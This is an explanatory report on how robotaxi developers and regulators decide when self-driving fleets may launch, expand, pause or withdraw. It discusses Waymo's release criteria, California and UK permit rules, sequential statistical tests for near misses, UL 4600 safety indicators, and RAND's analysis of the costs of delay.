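Waymo already applies some of these safeguards when it decides whether to release new software or enter a new city. It sets targets before each review and judges faults by the worst harm they could plausibly cause. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, is the most detailed public account of how a robotaxi company makes this decision. Regulators mostly decide where and in what conditions a company may operate, and let it choose how fast to expand within those limits.

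### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company runs this review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The twelve criteria fit into three groups:

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
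| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Driving behaviour | Collision avoidance | How well it avoids crashes that others start, compared with a model of an attentive human driver |
| | Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, get stranded or slow down too much |
| | Rules of the road | How often cars break traffic rules |
| | Vulnerable road users | How cars behave close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
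| | High severity | Performance in situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field data | Predicted collision risk | The crash rate to expect from the new version |
| | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| | Risk management | Whether staff are resolving the remaining risks on time |
| | Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new hazards after release |

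Some of the driving criteria use field data too, but events on the road mainly affect a release through the last four.

For **predicted collision risk**, Waymo estimates how many crashes of each severity the new version will have per million miles, and compares the result with human drivers. The estimate combines actual collisions with near-collisions that engineers have replayed in simulation. A simple version of the calculation would be:

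predicted crash rate = (actual crashes + near-collisions × average chance of a crash) / miles

If a fleet had two crashes in 2 million miles and 40 near-collisions that each had a 5% chance of becoming a crash, the predicted rate would be (2 + 2) / 2, or two crashes per million miles. Half of that rate comes from simulated replays of the near-collisions, so it depends heavily on how the simulated drivers react. Reviewers also consider how certain the comparison is, whether the new version does worse than earlier ones, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter. They use data from older versions and tests of the new one, so they must judge how much of the old data still applies.

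Under the **conservative severity estimates** criterion, staff rate each bug found on the road or in simulation by its worst plausible result. A car that drove into an empty closed lane would be rated as if it could have hit a worker. This protects well against outcome bias if someone reports the event as a bug. Waymo meets the criterion when every bug in scope has received an "appropriate disposition", which could mean either fixing the bug or accepting the risk.

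**Risk management** covers gaps between how the system should behave and how staff expect it to behave. Staff rate each gap by likelihood and severity. Any risk that stays above "very low" after attempts to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. Reviewers must approve each issue, and teams must resolve it on time. A release can apparently go ahead with an approved issue still open if its deadline has not passed.

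**Field safety** is the monitoring that continues after release. Staff look for hazards that nobody has already accepted, and they can suspend all or part of the service. The release review checks whether this monitoring works well enough. This criterion is the most relevant to the 38 days between the first known school-bus violation and the approval of a fix.

### Who approves a release, and on what terms

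Each criterion has an owner, a technical specialist who proposes its target and reports on how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each review begins, which makes it harder to lower a standard after seeing the results.

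The Safety Board can attach limits to an approval in four ways:

- It can choose the conditions in which the cars may drive, for example by leaving out dense fog.
- It can set gradual rollout windows, so that the new version reaches part of the fleet in each city first, under extra monitoring.
- It can cap the total miles the fleet may drive.
- It can decide how to split those miles between cities.

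The mileage cap limits how much harm an undetected fault can do, because expected crashes rise in proportion to miles driven.

The split of miles between cities matters when a hazard is more common in one of them. If cars drive 10% of their miles in heavy rain in one city and 2% in another, moving a million miles of driving from the wetter city to the drier one removes 80,000 miles in heavy rain.

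### What Waymo leaves open

Waymo does not publish the numerical targets, although some of its other papers describe how it sets them. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but must first settle which measures to use. That is a good reason not to propose an industry standard yet, but it doesn't explain why Waymo keeps its current targets private. Without the targets, outsiders cannot tell whether a release passed easily, narrowly, or only because Waymo had loosened a target.

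None of the twelve criteria takes formal priority over the others. Waymo reasons that a single failing indicator seldom shows that a risk is unreasonable, so reviewers weigh all twelve together. A strict rule for each criterion could block a version that prevents many injuries just because it stops in traffic slightly more often. But when reviewers weigh the criteria together, they could tolerate a serious weakness in one situation because the overall crash forecast is good. Favarò and colleagues add that a single event can still block a release or restrict a service. They say both have happened but don't describe the events.

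Waymo also assesses its own safety. To reduce confirmation bias, a team of safety specialists who are not responsible for the criteria writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it. But they all work for Waymo, and approvals involve product and operations staff, who may have reasons to want a launch. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to avoid this conflict of interest.

If Waymo considered the August 2025 software safety-relevant, that version should have gone through this review before it made cars pass stopped school buses. No review catches every fault, so one failure does not prove the process is poor. But the public cannot tell whether the tests missed the fault or reviewers saw signs of it and accepted the risk.

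Waymo says it published the criteria because the industry has no agreed way to decide when a vehicle is ready, and because it hopes its example will guide other companies and regulators.

### Aurora's safety case and the rules for software updates

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, has published the structure of its safety case. The top claim is that its trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with claims that the trucks are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and divides each into smaller claims that need evidence. Aurora completed the case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, before starting the service in spring 2025.

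This structure makes it easier to see which part of the argument an incident weakens. If a truck failed to detect debris, for example, Aurora would have to re-examine its evidence that the truck drives proficiently. But the public version consists mostly of claims without the supporting test results, and Aurora itself decides when the evidence is sufficient.

Rules for vehicle software updates address the narrower problem of getting the right software to the right car and installing it safely. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing updates, to keep track of software versions and to check whether an update affects anything that a regulator has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new approval. The standard ISO 24089 covers how to plan and carry out an update campaign. Neither sets a crash or near-miss rate at which a manufacturer must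 stop a rollout, and the United States does not apply the UN regulation.

### California's sequence of permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers as a commercial service. For light vehicles, the DMV's sequence is:

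| Permission | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained drivers and a description of the operating conditions |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Commercial driverless service | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case, and the past year's crashes, hard braking and immobilisations |
| Wider operating conditions | An updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles |

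One Waymo car could drive the 25,000 miles needed for a wider service in about six months. As with the earlier permits, almost all the evidence about rare failures has to come from the safety case.

According to the California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver in June 2026, but only six had received one to test without a driver.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that require a new approval. They include new areas, road types, vehicle models and operating hours, and the removal of a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. The list does not include new software or a larger fleet, so a company could replace its driving software and run ten times as many cars in the same area without a new DMV approval, even though either change starts a new stage of the rollout.

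Only speed increases of more than 15 mph need approval. A company could therefore raise its top speed from 45 to 60 mph on the same type of road without approval, even though a car needs about 78% more distance to brake from 60 mph.

The DMV approves an application if it concludes from the evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It can consult outside experts about the safety case. Companies must submit incident data, but no crash rate or number of hard stops automatically leads to refusal.

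Regulators can also approve an expansion long before a company begins it. In November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo to operate throughout the Bay Area, in Sacramento and in nearly all of Southern California. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Waymo had no public timetable for most of this area and still needed CPUC approval for San Diego. NHTSA had opened its school-bus investigation five weeks earlier, but California's rules did not require the DMV to wait for the result.

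The CPUC has its own four levels of permit, for service with or without a safety driver and with or without fares. According to Covington, the DMV's 2026 rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged. In March 2024, the CPUC allowed Waymo to carry passengers at up to 65 mph in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Los Angeles's transportation department had asked for formal hearings on disputed facts. The CPUC refused because it found no important factual dispute, and it cited Waymo's attention to continuous evaluation and improvement. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so it controlled the timing of that expansion.

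### The power to restrict part of a service

The California State Assembly paper describes how the DMV used its older power to suspend or revoke permits in the case of Pony.ai, another self-driving company. In October 2021, the company's software mistook a tiny rounding error for a location error and shut down the self-driving system. The test car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, then restored it in 2022 on the condition that a safety driver be present.

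Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to impose that kind of condition without suspending the permit first. It can reduce the fleet, limit the service to certain places, road types, weather or hours, or require a person in each car. Suspending a permit normally takes 30 days' notice, but if the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend or restrict the service immediately. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

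An open federal recall of a company's self-driving system is one kind of safety event with a formal consequence, because it lets the DMV suspend the affected cars immediately. Suspension is optional, and in some cases the DMV should not order it. For example, Waymo's November 2026 recall covered 4,488 cars, so a suspension could have removed its whole California fleet from city streets because of a fault on freeways.

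A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data showing how it has addressed the problem. The rules do not specify how many miles or successful encounters are needed, and the DMV has asked Waymo only for "sufficient evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Because Waymo's driverless cars are barred from California freeways, it has to rely on simulation, closed courses and cars with specialists behind the wheel, who may intervene before a mistake has its full effect.

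### San Francisco's proposal for performance-based permits

San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted the state to connect each expansion to measured performance. Its board approved a proposal by nine votes to none in September 2025, but has no power to impose it. San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) sets out five stages, with fleet limits based on population. For San Francisco, they would be roughly:

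| Stage | Fleet limit | Where and when | Miles needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 340 | Almost anywhere, at any time | None |
| Driverless pilot | 170 | Mostly quiet residential areas, evenings, up to 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Commercial service 1 | 340 | Same as the pilot | 1 million driverless |
| Commercial service 2 | 1,700 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings, up to 35 mph | 2 million driverless |
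| Commercial service 3 | 3,400 | Almost anywhere, at any time, up to 65 mph | 5 million driverless |

A company would also have to stay below limits for crashes and disruption. The crash limits are the same at every stage: 132 collisions with only property damage, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. The disruption limits become stricter as the company advances. For example, the limit for obstructing emergency workers falls from 7,000 cases per 100 million miles to 200.

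These limits are an unreliable test of a small fleet's safety. One injury in the first million miles would exceed the limit, because it is a rate of 100 per 100 million miles. Yet a fleet exactly as dangerous as the limit allows would have a 47% chance of no injuries over that distance, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 22% chance. A million miles without an injury is therefore weak evidence that the cars are safe. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority acknowledges that the proposal is mainly meant to limit the public's exposure to risk, and that proving safety takes much more data.

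Its worked example follows a fictional company, Omicron, that has one property-damage collision in 309,000 driverless pilot miles, a rate of 324 per 100 million miles. Omicron goes on provisional status and must report a falling rate every quarter. After 1.3 million miles it has had no more collisions, so its rate is down to 77 and it can advance. The rate would have fallen in the same way if Omicron had changed nothing and been lucky.

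The proposed limits are also poorly matched to how robotaxi companies report crashes. Jang estimates that Waymo had about seven reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Even if half of them caused no damage, Waymo would have more than twice the permitted rate of property-damage collisions. Its injury-crash rate, 67 per 100 million miles, is close to the limit of 75 injuries, though far below the rate for human drivers on the same streets. The limits come from national averages, which include many quieter roads and leave out many minor crashes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority calls the limits placeholders and recommends developing local ones.

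Under this proposal, if a company's incident data exceeded a limit, the regulator could hold the company at its current stage, move it back or revoke its permit. It could also decide not to act, for example if another driver had clearly caused the crash, but it would have to explain and document its decision. The measures do not include traffic violations, so a car that drove through an empty closed lane or passed a school bus without hitting anyone would usually not affect its company's progress.

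### Britain's pilot and authorisation routes

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates separate routes for pilots and full authorisation. For a pilot, a company can apply for a passenger-service permit lasting up to five years, even if its vehicles are still on trial. A taxi-like service also needs consent from the local licensing authority, a power that San Francisco lacks. In 2025, the government said it would allow these pilots from spring 2026, before the full system takes effect.

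The government can fully authorise a vehicle only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles that guide this decision must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a service with no human in charge needs a licensed operator.

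The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year. It can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets the requirements. The Act sets no number of crashes or near misses that would trigger these steps, so incident data will inform the decision but not determine it.

### An independent driving test from Michigan

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan proposed a two-component test that an outside organisation could run before a company deploys self-driving cars on a large scale (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The testers do not need access to the car's software, so the company cannot choose which internal results they see.

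Like a human driving test, the Behavioral Competency Test checks particular skills, such as responding when another car cuts in or a pedestrian steps into the road. For a cut-in, testers work out how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, then compare this with recorded human driving. The riskiest cases require harder braking than about 99% of the human responses. Testers leave out cases that are trivial or impossible.

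The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails the whole test. The researchers report 95% confidence in the skills that a car passes, but they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The 95% figure therefore mostly describes how much of the range of situations the cases cover. If a neural network handled a cut-in at one distance but failed at a slightly different one, the test could miss the failure.

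The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Dangerous events are rare in realistic traffic, so the simulator makes them more common and then corrects for this:

weight of each crash = probability in normal traffic / probability in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 normal encounters, but in 1 of every 10 simulated ones. Each resulting crash then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001. If these cut-ins cause 50 crashes in 1,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate in normal traffic is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 20,000 encounters.

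This component has no numerical pass mark, so someone would still have to decide what crash rate is acceptable.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports that the system passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, and collided with an oncoming vehicle that drifted into its lane in 71%. In about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

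Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi system, so these results are weak evidence about Waymo. But they show that the test can find serious faults. In one case, the car tried to steer around a vehicle entering a roundabout and got stuck. The researchers reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash data, so the similar rates are limited evidence that the simulator is accurate. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so its crash rate leaves out crashes caused by failing to notice a cyclist or a line of cones.

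On a real test track, a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases across two skills. The researchers ran this test only to show that the method works with a commercial car. If the cases were a random sample, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Only a collision counts as a failure, so near misses do not affect whether a car passes. Testers still measure how much room the car left and label its behaviour from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware passed the test for a vehicle drifting into its lane from the same direction, even though testers labelled its behaviour aggressive in 51% of attempts.

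The trial covered only daytime urban driving in good weather at up to 30 mph, so it would not have tested how a car handles a closed freeway lane. The researchers designed the list of skills so that testers could add to it. After each serious incident, a regulator could add a scenario, such as a line of cones approached at 65 mph or a school bus with its stop arm out, and require every company to pass it before expanding.

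## Rules for expanding, pausing and withdrawing

California's DMV can refuse an expansion because of a company's incident data, but no particular result obliges it to. A developer or regulator could instead decide in advance which events will let a fleet grow and which will stop it. The table compares three rules of this kind with case-by-case judgement:

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
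|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit: expand only if a defined near miss is rare enough | Frequent problems | Rare hazards, and events outside the definition | Driving time before each expansion |
| Single-event review: investigate any event that could have killed or badly injured someone | A new hazard, the first time someone recognises it | Events nobody recognises, and minor faults that add up | Staff time, which grows with the fleet |
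| Recurrence pause: stop in the affected conditions if a fault returns after a fix | Fixes that do not work | The first occurrence | Lost service, even if the fix removed most of the problem |
| Overall judgement: weigh all the evidence together | Combinations that no rule foresaw | Warnings that people explain away | Predictability, because outsiders cannot check it |

### A rate limit that allows constant checking

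Suppose a developer considers one near miss per 100,000 miles acceptable and three unacceptable. It wants at most about a 5% chance of stopping a fleet with the acceptable rate, and the same chance of expanding one with the unacceptable rate. It can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in manufacturing. The developer keeps a running score, where n is the number of near misses so far:

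score = n × ln 3 − 0.00002 × miles

Each near miss adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score because it is three times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. Each mile subtracts the difference between the two rates. The developer stops the rollout if the score reaches 2.94, which is ln(0.95 / 0.05), and expands it if the score falls to −2.94. Otherwise the fleet keeps driving at its current size.

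| Near misses so far | Expand after | Stop if they all happened within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147,000 miles | – |
| 1 | 202,000 miles | – |
| 2 | 257,000 miles | – |
| 3 | 312,000 miles | 17,600 miles |
| 4 | 367,000 miles | 72,500 miles |

Each near miss therefore adds about 55,000 miles to the distance needed for expansion. A fleet with the acceptable rate would drive about 300,000 miles on average before reaching a decision, which is ten weeks for 30 cars each driving 1,000 miles a week. By comparison, a fleet with the unacceptable rate would have a 22% chance of completing the California DMV's 50,000 test miles without a near miss.

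### Why repeated checks do not spoil the test

People who watch the data continuously can stop when the results look favorable. For example, 100,000 miles without a near miss would give 95% confidence that the rate is below three per 100,000 miles. But if a company restarts the count after every near miss, a fleet with exactly that rate has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Betschinske and colleagues call this optional stopping and warn that it gives an inadequate system extra chances to pass by luck.

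The sequential test keeps the earlier near misses in the score. The score can be converted into a ratio, e^score, which starts at 1. Each near miss triples the ratio, and every 100,000 miles divides it by about 7.4. At the acceptable rate, these effects cancel on average, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches the stopping point, here 19, is at most 1 in 19, or about 5%, as in the earlier test for robot policies. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of expanding a fleet with the unacceptable rate. The developer can therefore check the score after every mile without exceeding these limits.

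These guarantees don't cover fleets whose true rate falls between the two chosen rates. A fleet with two near misses per 100,000 miles, twice the acceptable rate, would have roughly a 40% chance of expanding. Betschinske and colleagues point out that both rates must be at least as strict as the real requirement for the test to reject every inadequate system. If the developer must reject anything worse than one per 100,000, it could test that rate against one per 300,000, but even with no near misses it would need about 442,000 miles before expanding.

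The test also assumes that near misses are independent. If seven cars make the same mistake at one badly marked closure, the score rises by 7.7 and the rollout stops at once. Stopping may be right, but the developer should decide beforehand whether to count such a cluster as one event or seven.

### What a software update does to the score

A sequential test assumes a constant rate, but updates and changing environments can break this assumption, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. Suppose a fleet has driven 140,000 miles without a near miss when the company installs new software that has the unacceptable rate. The fleet needs only about 7,000 more miles without a near miss to expand, and it has an 81% chance of completing them. The company would then release the new software based almost entirely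 on miles driven with the old version.

The safest response is to restart the score after every update that could affect driving. But a company could then release a new version whenever the score looked bad. If it tried five versions, all with the unacceptable rate, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 23%. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of restarts or by requiring the company to explain what each update corrected.

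Companies can also compare versions directly. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes how software engineers randomly assign users to the current version or a new one and continuously test for a difference in failures.

A robotaxi company could do the same with cars on the same streets. If both groups drive the same distance and the versions are equally safe, each near miss is equally likely to come from either group. The company could use the scoring method described earlier for robot policies, raising the score for each near miss with the new version and lowering it for each with the old one. Eight near misses in a row from the new version would take the score past 20, and the company would withdraw the update.

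### Monitoring after the fleet expands

Wald's test ends with a decision, but a larger fleet still needs monitoring. American vaccine safety researchers provide a precedent by checking weekly health records for side effects after a vaccine is in use. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated how such checks perform when an alarm requires a minimum number of events. Requiring three or four events instead of one can make the checks both faster and more likely to detect a real problem, because ruling out alarms based on one or two events lets researchers use a lower threshold later without causing more false alarms.

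Suppose a robotaxi company monitors a fleet for 2 million miles, expects one near miss per 100,000 miles and requires at least three before an alarm. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the results would be:

| True near-miss rate | Chance of an alarm | Average distance before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the expected rate | 94% | 662,000 miles |
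| Three times | Over 99% | 253,000 miles |
| Ten times | Over 99% | 33,000 miles |

At 6 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covers 662,000 miles in less than a day. The operator of a large fleet can therefore detect a rise in common near misses very quickly, if someone has defined and counted them. Detecting problems in rare situations, such as freeway closures, would take much longer.

### Responding to one event or a repeated fault

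A single-event review needs no mileage data, so a company can use it from the first day of a pilot. But if the fleet grows to 6 million miles a week and has one qualifying event per million miles, it needs six reviews a week, and reviewers may start approving them routinely. The company should reserve these reviews for events that could plausibly have killed or badly injured someone. Each review also needs a deadline. If the company still cannot explain the event by then, it should restrict driving in the affected conditions. Without a deadline, a review can become a reason to postpone action, as NASA's study of foam loss did before Columbia's last flight.

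*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains why one incident should not always stop a fleet. If a company has allowed for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident could be the one it expected. The company has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether incidents have exceeded that rate.

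Whether a recurrence after a fix justifies a pause depends partly on what the company claimed the fix would do. Suppose a fault occurred 50 times a month and an update removes 99% of the occurrences. The fleet would still have about a 39% chance of at least one recurrence in the next month. One recurrence would disprove a claim that the fault was gone and justify a pause, but it would be consistent with a predicted 99% reduction. Companies should therefore state what a fix will achieve before they resume service, and regulators should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

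The rule should count an incident as a recurrence when the car does the same thing again, such as entering a closed lane. If the rule required the same software cause, a company could treat each recurrence as a new fault and keep operating while it investigated.

### The four approaches applied to the closed-lane incidents

A single-event review would have started after the first Phoenix entry on April 11, because a worker could have been in the closed lane. Waymo began its review on April 20. A recurrence pause could have required the freeway restriction that Waymo imposed voluntarily after the May entries, if the rule counted missed ramp closures and lane closures as the same behaviour. It would certainly have stopped driverless freeway rides after the first entry that followed the June update. Outsiders can apply this rule using only the dates, but they cannot apply the rate limit because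 Waymo has not published its freeway mileage. With eight entries between October 1 and November 6, the worked test would have stopped the rollout if the cars had driven less than about 290,000 freeway miles, but allowed expansion if they had driven more than about 590,000. The larger figure is only about 2% of what the whole fleet would drive in the same length of time at its late-November pace, so a limit of one per 100,000 miles could easily be too lenient for an event this dangerous. Waymo used overall judgement when it paused freeway rides in May and began resuming them in the summer. Service then continued through the October entries until November, when California issued its order, also based on overall judgement. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Kelety (2026) quotes the DMV's spokesperson, who justified the order by pointing to "recurring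 incursions", which is close to the reasoning behind a recurrence pause.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, connects incident data to the safety case, which is the company's argument that its system is safe. The standard requires safety performance indicators, which Koopman and Kane define as measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement misses its threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise the safety case.

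For example, a company might claim that its cars reliably stay out of closed lanes. It could measure entries per 10,000 closures approached and set the threshold at one. If the cars exceed that threshold, the company can no longer rely on the claim, even if nobody was hurt and the overall crash rate is low. A measure of cornering smoothness would not qualify unless the safety case depended on it.

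Meeting every threshold does not prove that the claims are true. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that an indicator may catch only some violations of its claim, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. It suggests watching for accidents that happen when no lower-level indicator has missed its threshold. If a car enters a closed lane while every measure of cone and sign detection looks normal, the company is probably measuring the wrong things.

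According to Ratiu and colleagues, the standard does not let companies rely only on lagging indicators such as crashes. It strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with the harm that later occurs, which would show whether a company's near-miss counts help predict harm. It also requires companies to link each measurement to the configuration that produced it, so that data from an old version does not hide faults in a new one.

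UL 4600 leaves companies to choose suitable thresholds, and a weak threshold provides little protection. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that American law has not required carmakers to follow the industry's own safety standards before putting vehicles on public roads.

### Choosing between a restriction and a withdrawal

Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering the cars' speed to keeping them out of certain areas to grounding the fleet. The choice depends on how much the risk has increased, and a larger fleet leaves less time to decide.

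A restriction works only if the company knows which conditions to avoid. If cars fail to detect cyclists only in heavy rain, the company can suspend service when heavy rain is forecast. If they sometimes fail to detect cyclists and nobody knows why, no partial restriction is reliable, and the company should withdraw the driverless service. Withdrawal is also reasonable if the fault continues under the restrictions. The same is true if the company has concealed incidents, because every rule depends on honest data.

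A company that has withdrawn a version can often return to an older one while it investigates. It should first check that the older version lacks the fault and still works with the current maps and vehicles.

### Positive trust balance

Even with good indicators, a company has to release its first driverless cars before it can measure their death rate. A common standard is positive risk balance, which means that the cars cause less harm than human drivers would. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that nobody can establish this with high confidence before release. They propose that a company may deploy if it has good reason to expect acceptable safety and meets four conditions:

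- It has tested and analysed the system as far as is practicable.
- It has followed sound engineering methods.
- It monitors the deployed cars and responds to all incidents, including near misses.
- It has a strong safety culture, so that people act on what they find.

In one example, a company has driven 10 million miles in road tests and simulated 10 billion miles based on recordings of 100 million miles of driving. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 20 such types of event, about seven will probably be missing. Together, those seven would happen about once every 14 million miles, so the fleet would soon encounter situations that the simulations had never included.

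Positive trust balance allows more uncertainty at release in exchange for a stronger duty to respond afterwards. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a company can release a poor system because it will correct the faults later.

Outsiders cannot easily verify a company's safety culture or its commitment to respond to incidents. Rules set in advance would make part of that commitment testable. For example, a company could promise to suspend freeway service within 24 hours of a repeat entry into a closed lane, and a regulator could check whether it did.

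### The lives that delay could cost

The strongest objection to strict rules is that they can keep a safer system off the road. RAND, an American research organisation, made this case in 2017 in a report called *The Enemy of Good*. Its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of their scenarios:

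| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Across 500 scenarios, early release always saved more lives in the long term, and usually did in the short term.

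Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Early release looks especially good if the cars need widespread use to improve. If developers could improve them just as quickly with small fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the research.

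Koopman and Wagner mainly criticize the model for treating the cars' safety at release as known. By the earlier calculation, showing even a 20% improvement in the death rate takes more than 11 billion miles of driving, so a company could not know before release that its cars were 10% safer. If the cars could be either 10% safer than human drivers or 50% more dangerous, and the chance that they are more dangerous is above one in six, releasing them would increase deaths on average at first. Faster improvement could still make up for this later, but a small first stage would provide some of that improvement while putting fewer people at risk.

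Kalra herself thought the right answer was probably between the two extremes, partly because public backlash against a crash could stop the whole industry. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra proposed limits on fleet size that rise when the cars meet safety targets. In their example, 5,000 cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would cover 60 million miles, enough to detect a 10% reduction in crashes or a 15% reduction in injuries, but usually not a change in deaths. A fleet of 20,000 cars would also be enough to detect a difference in deaths of more than 55%. The limit could then rise to 50,000 and 100,000 cars before being removed.

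The argument that delay causes harm is also much weaker against a narrow pause than against a 20-year wait. By the earlier estimate, stopping all of Waymo's service for a week could lead to about 19 more injury crashes. That estimate is based on a comparison that excludes freeways, so it does not show that pausing only freeway rides would lead to any additional injury crashes.

### Gaming the thresholds and hiding near misses

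A company can meet a near-miss threshold by moving its cars to easier roads, without making them safer. Suppose its cars have 3 near misses per 100,000 miles on busy streets and 0.3 on quiet ones. If they drive the same distance on each, the combined rate is 1.65. If the company moves 90% of the driving to quiet streets, the rate falls to 0.57. Koopman and Wagner list such "easy" miles among the reasons to distrust road-test results. A regulator can counter this by setting separate limits for each type of road and requiring enough driving on each.

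Excluding events that were legally someone else's fault creates another loophole. Koopman and Widen give the example of robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as cars with human drivers. The driver behind might be to blame every time, but the robotaxis could still be causing these crashes by braking unexpectedly. A fair count should include every crash and near miss, with fault recorded separately.

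Regulators should set the definitions before the test begins and apply them automatically to the logs. When they have to correct a bad definition, they should recalculate the old results too, so that a company cannot improve its record by changing what counts.

Penalties create a harder problem. In the worked test, each recorded near miss adds 55,000 miles to the driving a company needs before it can expand. An engineer who finds one that the software missed therefore helps safety but delays the launch, and fines would make this conflict worse.

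Separating reporting from punishment would help, as it does in aviation. Regulators would fine companies for concealing incidents but not for reporting them honestly. A report of an immediate danger must still lead to a restriction, so companies will always have some reason to avoid finding near misses. Regulators should therefore check random samples of company logs for unreported incidents.

### Who bears the risk while evidence accumulates

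The people at risk are often not the ones who benefit. Passengers get a ride they chose and the company earns the fare, but a highway worker near the robotaxi gets neither. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer, and say that road workers, children, older people and people with disabilities are among those who may be especially vulnerable. They cite another researcher's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 additional pedestrians. Many people would consider that unacceptable, even though the car saves 900 lives overall.

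If the first self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers, releasing them early exposes today's road users to extra risk so that later road users can have safer cars. Koopman and Widen consider this ethically controversial, partly because the future benefit is uncertain.

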